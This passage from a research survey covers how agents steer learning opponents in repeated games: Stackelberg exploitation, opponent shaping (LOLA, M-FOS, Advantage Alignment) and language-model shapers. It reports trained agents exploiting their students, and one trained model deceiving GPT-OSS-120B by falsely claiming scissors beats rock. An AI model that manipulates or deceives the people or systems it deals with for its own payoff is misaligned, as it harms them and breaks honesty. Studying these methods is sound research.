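| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Her Stackelberg value is 0. She wants the student to play Right while she plays Bottom, but if she plays Bottom more than half the time, his best response is Mid. Suppose she plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. After the first half, the student's running totals are 50 for Left, −5,000 for Mid and 0 for Right. Left's total falls below Right's after about 50 rounds of Bottom, and Mid's total doesn't get back to 0 until the last round, so a mean-based student plays Right for almost the whole second half. She earns about 9,900 in total, or nearly 1 per round.

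The learner's regret stays low throughout, because no single action would have earned him much over the whole game. His swap regret is almost 5,000, since he could have earned 1 a round by playing Mid in the rounds where he played Right.

Fikioris and colleagues show that a learner can keep his regret low over every stretch of rounds, as well as over the whole game, and still be exploited. In a game where each player has three actions, they describe a learner with this guarantee from whom the other player can extract an average of 1/2, although her Stackelberg value is 1/3. They also cite results showing that low swap regret is both necessary and sufficient for protection. If the players have budgets to spend over the game, no learner can keep his regret low against every opponent, because he can't know whether to spend now or save. They nevertheless design a learner who limits the other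 player to the equivalent of her Stackelberg value in games with budgets.

The designer's own agent could also be a learner, but Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, if both players use no-swap-regret methods, at least one would do significantly better by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead. Zero-sum games are an important exception.

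### The deception bonus

Ahmadi and colleagues define the deception bonus as how much more the best planned sequence of moves earns in total than the best fixed mixture, whose total is the Stackelberg value times the number of rounds. They count random play as unpredictable rather than deceptive if the odds are public and never change. In Deng and colleagues' game, the bonus over 10,000 rounds is about 9,900.

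The size of the bonus varies widely between games. It is zero if the student has a dominant action, because nothing the teacher does will change his behaviour. In other games it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when all payoffs are small. To see what is typical, Ahmadi and colleagues ran 500 trials for each setting, drawing payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and computing the bonus against a student who always picks the action with the best record. The average bonus was consistently low in games where the two players' payoffs were independent. It was much larger in zero-sum games, where it grew with the number of actions.

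The zero-sum result is consistent with the theorem that a teacher can't beat her Stackelberg value when payoffs always add up to the same number, because that theorem is about no-regret learners. The student in these experiments isn't one, since he never randomises and an opponent who knows his rule always knows his next move. Against a no-regret learner, the average bonus per round in a zero-sum game would shrink to zero. The low figure for the other games comes from small games and one kind of student, but it suggests that a fixed mixture often gets a teacher most of what she could gain.

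### When the student's payoffs are hidden

All of this requires the teacher to know the student's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* shows that she otherwise can't guarantee herself her Stackelberg value, even if she has narrowed his payoffs down to two possible tables. For any method she uses, there is a no-regret learner who gives her the Stackelberg value if he has the first table but leaves her short of it by a fixed amount per round if he has the second. She could steer him in either case if she knew which table was his, but a no-regret learner can make a limited number of mistakes and use them to hide his payoffs.

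She only needs to know which of his actions is best against each of her mixtures, not his exact payoffs. A close estimate is enough if she leaves a margin for error, but the share of the game she spends estimating must approach zero as the game gets longer. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* describes two kinds of student whose play reveals enough. The first has two actions and, after each round, shifts towards the one that would have given him a higher payoff. If she can see his probabilities, she can tell from the direction of the shift which side of his switching point her last mixture was on. If she also has two actions, she can halve the range each time, and ten halvings locate the point to within 0.1 percentage points. The second student uses a standard update rule with a step size she knows, so she can try each of her actions in turn and calculate his payoffs from the size of his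 shifts.

Without such knowledge of his rule, she can still test mixtures by playing each until he settles on a response. How long this takes depends on how fast he forgets earlier rounds. Brown and colleagues show that if his regret is low over every stretch of rounds, the number of rounds she needs is polynomial in the number of tests. If his regret is low only when counted from the first round, each test may have to outweigh all the earlier rounds. If each test must be as long as all the earlier ones together, 20 tests take about half a million times as long as the first.

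This positive result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the designer only has to come within a fixed distance of the Stackelberg value, and because the result relies on two further assumptions. The student's regret must be low at every point in the game, and each action that is ever his best response must be a best response to a reasonable share of her mixed strategies.

Some of the delay is unavoidable. Brown and colleagues construct games in which the designer needs exponentially many rounds to discover how a certain mean-based learner responds, but only polynomially many for any no-swap-regret learner, from which she can extract nothing extra.

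*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) gets around the slow forgetting by having the teacher look for a mixture that no small change would improve much, rather than the best one. She moves her average play in small steps and watches for changes in the student's response, so she never has to outweigh the whole history. Under some conditions on the payoffs, the time this takes is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in the precision she wants. The mixture she finds may be far worse for her than the best one.

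A teacher who wants to teach only one action has an easier task, because she needs only a single mixture with a margin and can see from the student's moves whether she has found one.

### How hard the best plan is to compute

Even a teacher who knows the payoffs and the learning rule may be unable to find the best sequence of moves, except in small games where she can compute it exactly. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose average payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best when the student uses multiplicative weights. This holds even if the student changes his behaviour very slowly.

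*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* extends the result to a wide range of mean-based learners, and to teachers who may randomise. The proof turns a well-known hard problem into a game. The problem is to choose as many points in a network as possible with no two linked. In the game, the teacher must set up each point she chooses by shifting the student's totals, and she later collects a payoff from it. The student also has other actions that cut her payoff if she sets up two linked points. A teacher who could plan well in such games could therefore solve the network problem.

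Zero-sum games are much easier if the student has low regret. The same paper shows that the teacher can play the best reply to his current mixture in every round, and her total payoff will fall short of the best plan's by no more than his regret. Overman (2026), in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*, studies the next simplest class, in which the two players' payoff matrices sum to a matrix of rank 1. Computers can find Nash equilibria of these games efficiently, but Overman proves that planning against a continuous version of multiplicative weights is still hard. This is true even if the teacher must use the same mixture throughout, because in a short game her payoff depends on how the student learns as well as on the strategy he ends up with.

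These results matter less to a teacher who only wants to teach a chosen action or come close to the Stackelberg value, because linear programming quickly finds a fixed mixed strategy for either aim. It is hard to compute how to get any payoff available beyond that value.

### Several learners at once

With two or more students, the teacher is no longer guaranteed her Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each get 1 if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. The teacher has only one action, and she gets 1 if the learners match on the second option and 0 if they match on the first. Her Stackelberg value is 1, but only because its definition assumes that the learners will settle on the equilibrium she prefers. They can instead match on the first option forever without regret, which leaves her with 0.

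The designer may do worse than in any Nash equilibrium between the students. In a second example, she gets 0 when the students' actions match, 1 for one kind of mismatch and −1 for the other. Every Nash equilibrium between the students gives her an average of 0. But two students with low swap regret can cycle through both matches and the mismatch that gives her −1, so her average is −1/3.

D'Andrea proves that the designer can always secure a weaker value against such learners. Each of the designer's mixtures has a worst case, which is the correlated equilibrium among the learners that is worst for her, and the weaker value is the best of these worst cases. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no learner could gain by replacing one action with another wherever it occurs. In the second example, the value is exactly −1/3.

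The bound on missed lessons still holds with several students if the designer's mixture makes the wanted action better for each student by at least κ, whatever the other students do. Each student then misses the lesson at most R/κ times, as he would alone. The bound may not hold when a student's best action depends on what the others have learned.

Several students also have a harder time protecting themselves from the designer than one student does. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers whose pricing programs face the owner of an online marketplace. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by changing her behaviour over time, because the sellers' separate guarantees don't rule out every pattern of joint play that she can exploit. Collina and colleagues construct learning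 methods that together remove this advantage, but the sellers have to coordinate on them and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that, in general, no efficient methods can combine this protection with low regret unless an efficient randomised algorithm can compute Nash equilibria.

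## Training agents to teach other learners

A designer often can't compute the best lesson, even if she knows the student's payoffs and learning rule. She can instead have the teacher learn to teach by practising on students. The teacher starts with an arbitrary way of playing and gradually shifts towards play that gives the designer higher payoffs as the students adapt. Researchers call this opponent shaping, although the "opponent" may share the teacher's interests.

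### Looking one step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first widely used method. LOLA adjusts a policy's parameters, the numbers that set the probability of each move in each situation. A player who remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma needs five parameters, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

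Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the teacher's and the student's parameters, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected discounted payoffs. An ordinary policy-gradient learner keeps making small changes in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. For the teacher, this would be

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁

where δ is the step size and ∇₁V₁ lists the slopes of V₁ with respect to each of her parameters. This rule treats the student as fixed. LOLA assumes that he is about to take an ordinary step of his own, η∇₂V₂, and maximises the teacher's payoff after that step. This adds a second term:

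change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the teacher gains when the student's parameters change, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the teacher's parameters alter the direction of the student's next step.

A simplified version of the 1996 dilemma shows what the extra term does. Suppose the student cooperates with the same probability in every round, while the teacher has one probability of cooperating after he cooperated and another after he defected. All three probabilities start at one half, and both players care about their average payoff. The ordinary gradient is −2.5 for each of the teacher's probabilities, so it pushes her towards constant defection. But her average payoff rises at a rate of 21 with the student's probability of cooperating, and the slope that drives his next step rises at a rate of 23 with her first probability. The extra term for that probability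 is the product of these two rates and η, which is 483η. For her second probability, the extra term is −399η. If η is above about 0.0052, her first probability rises and her second falls, which moves her towards tit-for-tat.

Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Two ordinary learners playing each other ended up with −1.98 each. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54, so both did better than the two ordinary learners.

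To compute the extra term, the teacher needs the student's parameters, payoffs, learning rule and step size. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from the student's moves, in a game where two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player earns a point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. When pairs of LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. With estimated parameters, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% they would get by ignoring colour.

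### Rewarding the whole course of learning

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) uses two nested loops instead of looking one step ahead. In the inner loop, a student with a random initial policy takes 50 learning steps against a teacher with a fixed strategy. In the outer loop, the program adds up the teacher's payoffs over all 50 steps and adjusts the strategy to raise that total. It repeats this process 10,000 times, each time with a new student.

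The program can adjust the teacher's strategy in two ways. If it has access to the student's learning rule, it can calculate how a change in the strategy would affect every later step. Otherwise, it tries 256 slightly altered strategies and moves towards those that earned more, which requires only the results of the lessons.

Balaguer and colleagues tested the trained teacher in 12 games with two players and two actions each, including the prisoner's dilemma. They compared it with tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, constant cooperation, constant defection, random play and, in the version with access to the learning rule, a LOLA teacher. The trained teacher earned clearly more than any of these in the prisoner's dilemma and about as much as the best of them in the other 11 games. So in most of these games, a designer who picks the right simple strategy can do about as well as one who trains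 a teacher.

The outer loop addresses the same problem as Brafman and Tennenholtz's 1996 planning method, but it estimates the teacher's total by sampling complete lessons instead of working through every possible state of the student. It can therefore handle students with far too many states to list. However, it may settle on a strategy that is not the best, and it needs many learning steps from the students: 128 million with 256 variants, 10,000 rounds of adjustment and 50 steps per lesson. Balaguer and colleagues also search a narrower set of plans than Brafman and Tennenholtz did, since their teacher can't change her strategy as the student's estimates change.

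In a second experiment, the trained agent divides a common pool of money among four participants. Each participant receives some money and decides how much to put into the pool, which then grows by 60%. The agent aims to raise the participants' average earnings. If it divides the pool equally, participants get back only 0.4 of each unit they put in, so each does best by contributing nothing. The agent is more like a principal who pays the players than like an embedded teacher, though it can pay out only what is in the pool.

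The trained agent did better than equal division, random division and two proportional rules. One of those rules returns money in proportion to the amount each participant put in, so each gets back 1.6 times their own contribution and does best by contributing everything. The trained agent can therefore beat this rule only by getting participants to contribute sooner, which matters a lot because the inner loop has just ten learning steps.

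Balaguer and colleagues then tried the agent on people. They recruited 236 groups of four online and paid bonuses based on earnings. Each group played one ten-round game with equal division and then played under two of the division rules in varying order. The trained agent again produced the highest earnings, although it had practised only on simulated learners. When a participant dropped out, the experimenters substituted random moves and later excluded those moves from the analysis, which removed 39% of the responses. Many of the remaining participants had therefore played alongside partners that moved at random, so the result is weaker evidence about groups of four people who are all adapting.

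The M-FOS method, from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), lets the teacher change her strategy during the lesson. It treats each episode of the repeated game as one move in a larger game. Before each episode, the teacher sees both players' latest policies and picks her next one, so her choice can depend on what the student has learned so far, as in the 1996 method. Training maximises her total payoff over 100 episodes.

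In the same dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −2.14. The learner would have got at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often enough, then alternates between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner improves its policy in small steps, so it is always adjusting to a policy that M-FOS is about to drop.

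Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a student that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and works out a near-optimal reply. Switching no longer helps against this student. M-FOS instead learned a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies and scored −0.71 on average. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) counts this as a case of a learning program independently finding strategies that human theorists had identified only recently.

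*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) objects that M-FOS has to practise on students it can repeatedly reset to their starting point, which real opponents are unlikely to allow. A designer would have to practise on a simulated student and hope that the real one learns similarly. The experiment with people in *The Good Shepherd* is some evidence that this can work.

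### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's extra term tracks how every parameter of one player affects every parameter of the other, which is impractical for large neural networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derive a much cheaper rule. It uses advantages, which measure how much better a round turned out for a player than the player could expect on average in that situation, counting later consequences. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage A₁ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ in round t with

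A₁(t) + βγ × [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), over earlier rounds k] × A₂(t)

Here A₂ is the co-player's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the weight of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far, with more weight on recent rounds. The better it has gone, the more strongly the agent favours actions that are good for the co-player, but if it has gone badly, the agent favours actions that hurt the co-player.

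Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9 and defecting now would give the co-player an advantage of −3. The added term is −5.4 if the sum is 2, which discourages defection, and 5.4 if the sum is −2, which encourages it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with this rule learned something close to tit-for-tat.

The derivation assumes that the co-player tries to maximise his payoff and picks actions by the Boltzmann rule with inverse temperature β. He will therefore do more of whatever the agent makes rewarding. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's extra term is also a sum of products of the two players' advantages.

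They tested the method in a larger game in which seven agents pick apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two greedy agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a greedy reference agent scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. These figures are for the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably score lower.

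Zhou and colleagues' agents, called Reciprocators, work on a similar principle. Each keeps a running balance of how much the other player has helped or harmed it, minus what it has already done in return. It receives an extra internal reward equal to this balance multiplied by the effect of its current action on the other player. The balance resembles the "guilt" that Crandall and Goodrich's agent tracks, but Reciprocators learn both their estimates of these effects and how to respond. They can influence a student while both are learning, without resetting him. Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators led purely selfish learners to behave in ways that benefited both players.

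### Language models as teachers and students

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could shape another through its moves alone. M-FOS uses separate programs to play the game and to steer the student. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) had already merged the two into one network, but that network needs a form of internal memory that most language models lack. The 2025 paper's method, ShapeLLM, puts the memory in the prompt instead.

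Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each prompt gives the rules and the last pair of moves, and the model answers with a single token, such as C or D. A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. The student's weights change after every episode, while the shaper's change only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff over all five episodes. The shaper's prompt also includes a running count of every outcome in the trial so far. The shaper can therefore see signs of how the student is changing, and training rewards it for steering those changes.

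After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. These are the average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its student | What the student could guarantee itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 |
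| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's reward for mutual cooperation doubled | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1 |

In the ordinary dilemma, a player can earn at most 4, by defecting while the other cooperates, so an average of 3.96 means that the shaper nearly always defected and the student nearly always cooperated. The shaper got there by cutting its cooperation sharply at first, holding it steady for a while so that the student kept cooperating, and then slowly withdrawing it. One likely reason the student did not recover is that, once it cooperated almost every time, it had few experiences of defecting to learn from.

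In matching pennies, an average of 0.99 means the shaper won about 99.5% of rounds. The shaper had to choose before seeing the student's move, so training must have made the student almost completely predictable.

Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the first three games with students that initially chose the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Across these students, the shaper averaged 3.97 in the dilemma, 0.98 in matching pennies and 2.98 in chicken. But they adjusted some of the shaper's training settings for each game and student, so these results don't show that a shaper would succeed against an unfamiliar student without such tuning.

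They also checked whether the shaper won because its prompt contained more information, by giving one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode. This learner gained nothing in the dilemma or in matching pennies. In chicken, its results depended on how the other player's actions were labelled. It averaged 2.60 against 1.38 with the original labels, but new labels changed how the other player behaved at the start, and the better-informed learner then got 1.00 against 3.00. A shaper facing the same relabelled student earned nearly 3. The extra information alone was therefore not enough. The shaper also kept its counts from one episode to the next and was trained on the reward from the whole trial, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

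### When shaping exploits and when it leads to cooperation

These results support the objection that shaping often leads a teacher trained to raise her own payoff to exploit her students. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes exploitation as the common result when M-FOS trains against ordinary learners. Both M-FOS and ShapeLLM left students with lower payoffs than they could have guaranteed themselves.

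But ShapeLLM was just as selfish in the stag hunt, where it helped its student. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, but hunting stag alone earns nothing. Hunting hare earns 3 if the other player hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Two ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs. With a shaper, both players ended up hunting stag in every run, because the shaper's best outcome is also the student's best. In matching pennies, a shaper can gain only by making the student lose.

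Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, show why a designer should first check whether a game has a conflict between private and collective interest. They studied a simulation in which companies can spend money to reduce climate risk. With the default settings, even a very strong incentive for investors to favour green companies barely changed the outcome, so there was hardly any conflict to resolve. They then made the spending 70 times as effective, which created a conflict. In that version, agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those with the green incentive.

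In the prisoner's dilemma, the result depends on the teacher's objective. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the teacher's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the student's payoffs unchanged, every run ended in mutual cooperation. With this higher reward, the teacher's objective is close to the teacher's task in the 1996 experiments.

A more generous objective can work less well. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. In their version of the dilemma, this gives the shaper 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, and 4 for any other outcome. The shaper then does better by cooperating whatever the student does, so in equilibrium the shaper cooperates and the student defects. A designer who wants the student to cooperate therefore has to give the shaper a reason to withhold cooperation when the student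 defects.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment to train language models to do this. In one of their games, two players divide coins after exchanging messages. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Over many rounds, both do best if they report their hands honestly and let the winner take all the coins.

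To see what a selfish student would learn, they froze a trained agent and trained a new model against it to maximise its own reward. The new model learned to cooperate, because the frozen agent punished greedy proposals and returned to cooperating once the other player did. Another new model, trained against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, learned to exploit it. The new model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

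This is embedded teaching of a selfish student, but the training is not fully reliable. Two of eight runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model family failed. The trained agents also took advantage of partners that always cooperated, earning 44.9 to the partner's 37.1 in the coin-splitting game. Advantage Alignment requires the other agents' rewards during training, but not once the agent is trained.

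Selfish agents can also come to cooperate if each shapes the other's learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 each, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, and two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01. The M-FOS agents reached this score by training first against ordinary learners and then increasingly against each other.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks that, like language models, read the whole history of the game before each move. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. Agents were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out from the partner's moves during the 100 rounds. Agents trained this way moved towards cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

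To find the cause, Weis and colleagues studied the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its partner and find the best reply within a single game. It was therefore learning during each game, even though its weights stayed the same. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. They then trained two such extorters against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating more and adapted to the other's pressure during the game, and further training reinforced the change until both cooperated.

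When Weis and colleagues told the agents who their partner was, or removed the fixed strategies from training, the agents ended up defecting. In both cases they no longer needed to work out a partner's strategy from its moves, so training did little to make them adaptable enough for another agent to influence.

Mutual shaping can also go badly. LOLA treats the other player as an ordinary learner, which is wrong when that player also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls such agents "arrogant" because each acts as if it can shape the other without adapting in return, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same cause. In Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, where each player scores −100 in a crash, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96.

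Being able to shape other learners does not always protect an agent from one that looks further ahead. Foerster and colleagues found no gain from a version of LOLA that anticipates another LOLA agent. It averaged −1.17 against ordinary LOLA, which averaged −1.14, and two ordinary LOLA agents did better than either. But in Lu and colleagues' experiments, M-FOS scored −0.73 against LOLA, which scored −2.09. They got this result by training M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful policies. When they used a standard reinforcement-learning method instead, the scores were nearly even, at −1.03 and −1.02.

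The designer of an embedded teacher can choose what the teacher is rewarded for in training, but she can't decide whether the student will shape the teacher in return, and she may not be able to change the game. If she rewards the teacher for its own payoff in a game like the prisoner's dilemma, it may well learn to exploit a student who only adapts.

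## What teaching costs and whether the lesson lasts

The teachers in the 1996 prisoner's dilemma aimed only to make the student cooperate as often as possible. A designer may also care how much her own agent gets done, and teaching even an easy lesson can reduce that substantially. Brafman and Tennenholtz showed this with a game in which two agents push a block along a path for 10,000 rounds.

### The block-pushing game

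In each round, each agent pushes either gently or hard. A gentle push moves the block a distance h and a hard push moves it c times as far. Every hard push therefore adds the same extra distance, and the designer wants as many as possible out of a maximum of 20,000. Both agents earn more the further the block moves, but each would rather leave the hard pushing to the other. The student's payoff comes first:

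| | Teacher pushes hard | Teacher pushes gently |
|---|---|---|
| **Student pushes hard** | 3, 3 | 2, 6 |
| **Student pushes gently** | 6, 2 | 1, 1 |

Preemption works here. If the teacher always pushes gently, the student gets 2 for pushing hard and 1 for pushing gently, so he learns to push hard. But she then makes no hard pushes, so their combined total of hard pushes cannot exceed 10,000. She can do somewhat better by pushing hard at random with probability q. He then averages 2 + q for pushing hard and 1 + 5q for pushing gently, so he still prefers to push hard as long as q is below a quarter, which raises the limit to 12,500.

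Brafman and Tennenholtz tried something else. Their teacher pushes gently for the first K rounds and hard in all the rest. The student is a blind Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the rate in the prisoner's dilemma experiments. Over 50 runs, the average number of hard pushes peaked at an intermediate K, and performance changed sharply close to the peak. With a well-chosen K, the student pushed hard most of the time and the total was much higher than constant gentle pushing could achieve. Two learners playing each other managed only 7,618 hard pushes. (The paper's text counts both agents' pushes, although the caption to its graph mentions only the student's.)

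### Why the student keeps pushing hard

Once the teacher starts pushing hard, the lesson is out of date, because the student would now get 6 for pushing gently and only 3 for pushing hard. He doesn't notice at first, since he updates his estimate of the payoff from pushing gently only when he tries it.

A calculation from his update rule shows why the choice of K matters so much. Suppose that his estimates start at zero and that his temperature is 0.5, the level at which the falling temperature in the other 1996 experiments settles. On average, two values of K then lead to these results:

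| | K = 500 | K = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **His estimate for pushing hard at the switch** | 0.50 | 1.56 |
| **His estimate for pushing gently at the switch** | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| **His chance of pushing gently** | 35% | 9% |
| **Expected rise per round, hard estimate** | 0.0016 | 0.0013 |
| **Expected rise per round, gentle estimate** | 0.0021 | 0.0005 |
| **Both agents' hard pushes in 10,000 rounds** | about 10,150 | about 17,300 |

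After 500 gentle rounds, the learner still tries gentle pushing so often that its estimate rises faster than the estimate for hard pushing and soon overtakes it. He then leaves the hard pushing to the teacher. After 2,000 gentle rounds, he tries gentle pushing so seldom that the estimate for hard pushing moves further ahead. Increasing K further protects the lesson better, but the teacher gives up one of her own hard pushes for each additional gentle round, so the total starts to fall again.

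Even with K at 2,000, the lesson doesn't last forever. When the game ends, the student still pushes gently in fewer than 4% of rounds, but each gentle push raises his estimate for that action. If the game continued, he would come to prefer pushing gently after about 13,400 rounds.

More exploration would undo the lesson sooner. Suppose the learner rates hard pushing at 3 and gentle pushing at 1. After n further gentle pushes, his estimate for gentle pushing is 6 − 5 × 0.999ⁿ, which passes 3 at the 511th push. At temperature 0.5, he starts by pushing gently about once in 56 rounds and needs about 6,500 rounds to make those 511 pushes. At temperature 1, he starts at about once in 8 rounds and needs only about 2,000. With the learning rate of 0.1 from the other experiments, five gentle pushes would be enough.

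The teacher could not do this to a no-regret student. Compared with always pushing gently, the student loses 3 in every round in which both push hard and gains 1 in every round in which only he does. To keep his regret low, he must limit the rounds in which both push hard to about a third of the number in which only he does, so both push hard in at most about a quarter of all rounds. In a long game, any teacher can therefore get at most 12,500 hard pushes per 10,000 rounds from the pair, and the simple random mixture already comes close to that.

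### Lessons that stay true

A lesson lasts longer if following it still benefits the student after the teaching ends. In the driving game, once the student has learned to keep right, doing so remains his best choice as long as the teacher also keeps right, and she has no reason to stop. Exploration then strengthens the lesson, because he gets a worse result whenever he tries the left.

In such games, a temporary push can have a permanent effect. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, give an example with two Boltzmann Q-learners. If both choose their first action, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 2. If both choose their second, they get 5 and 4 respectively, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. The learners start near the second outcome, with the first player taking his first action only 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues raise his temperature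 until the learners have only one resting point left, then lower it to its original value. He now takes his first action 99.7% of the time, although the payoffs and temperatures are the same as at the start. The change benefits the first player but leaves the second worse off.

Yang and colleagues point out that this takes finite effort, whereas a designer who relies on payments usually has to keep paying. Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, apply the same idea to a population stuck with a wasteful technology. Their planner taxes the payoffs from both the old and the new technology at the same rate. For Boltzmann learners, this amounts to a higher temperature, so they experiment more. In the paper's illustration, the wasteful technology's share drops from 69% just before a critical tax level to 15% just after it. The planner then removes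 the tax, and the population moves the rest of the way to the better technology. Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues prove that the method still works if limited disturbances, even hostile ones, affect learning.

An embedded teacher can't tax the student or change his temperature. But in a coordination game, she can use her own moves to get him past the tipping point, and after that his own payoffs keep him there. In the block-pushing game, his payoffs won't keep him pushing hard, because both agents pushing hard is not an equilibrium.

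### Leading a teammate by the cheapest path

When both agents want the same outcome, the lesson stays true once the student has learned it, and the designer's problem is to teach it while giving up as little reward as possible. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem for agents that must cooperate without having planned to. One example is a new Mars rover that has to work with a much older one. The new rover has more information about the planet but can't send the old one messages, so it can only lead by example.

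Their teammate looks at the leader's most recent moves, assumes that she will go on choosing each action equally often, and picks his best response. In this example, each number is the payoff to the team:

| | Teammate plays a | Teammate plays b | Teammate plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Leader plays B** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Leader plays C** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair has settled on A and a, which earns 25 a round, and the leader wants to reach C and c, which earns 40. Stone and colleagues measure the cost of a path by how much less the team earns along the way than if it got 40 every round.

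Suppose the teammate responds only to her last move. If she switches straight to C, he is still playing a, so the team gets 0 in that round. He then plays c. The team's payoffs are 25, 0, and then 40 in every later round, a total loss of 15 + 40 = 55 compared with getting 40 every round. If she plays B before C, the payoffs are 25, 10, 33, and then 40 in every later round, a total loss of 15 + 30 + 7 = 52. The longer path loses less because it avoids the round with no payoff.

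If he instead remembers her last three moves, the direct path is cheaper. She has to play C twice before he moves to c, which costs 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. On the gradual path she has to play B twice and then C three times, which costs 15 + 60 + 21 = 96. (The paper prints 106, apparently because it counts the first term as 25, but the direct path wins either way.)

When the teammate remembers only one move, the path that loses the least payoff is easy to compute. It never needs to use the same row or column twice, since the leader could cut out the steps in between. A program can therefore build the best paths one step at a time, in time proportional to d³ if each agent has about d actions. For longer memories the problem is NP-hard, and Stone and colleagues' method takes time exponential in the memory length. In under 30 seconds on a 1 GHz laptop, it solved games with 60 actions per agent when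 the teammate remembered one move, but only games with four actions per agent when the teammate remembered five. It is also unknown how long the best path can be for teammates with longer memories.

In small games, the leader's best path is usually to go straight to the target action. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with three actions per player and a one-move memory, and in 956 of them this was the best path from every starting point. With ten actions per player, that was true in only 72 of 1,000 games.

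A teammate with a longer memory can also reach the best outcome and then leave it. In one example, he makes the right choice while he still remembers some of the leader's older moves. As those moves drop out of his memory, he switches to another action for a round, and he returns only when he remembers nothing but the target action. The leader therefore has to keep playing the target action until it fills his memory.

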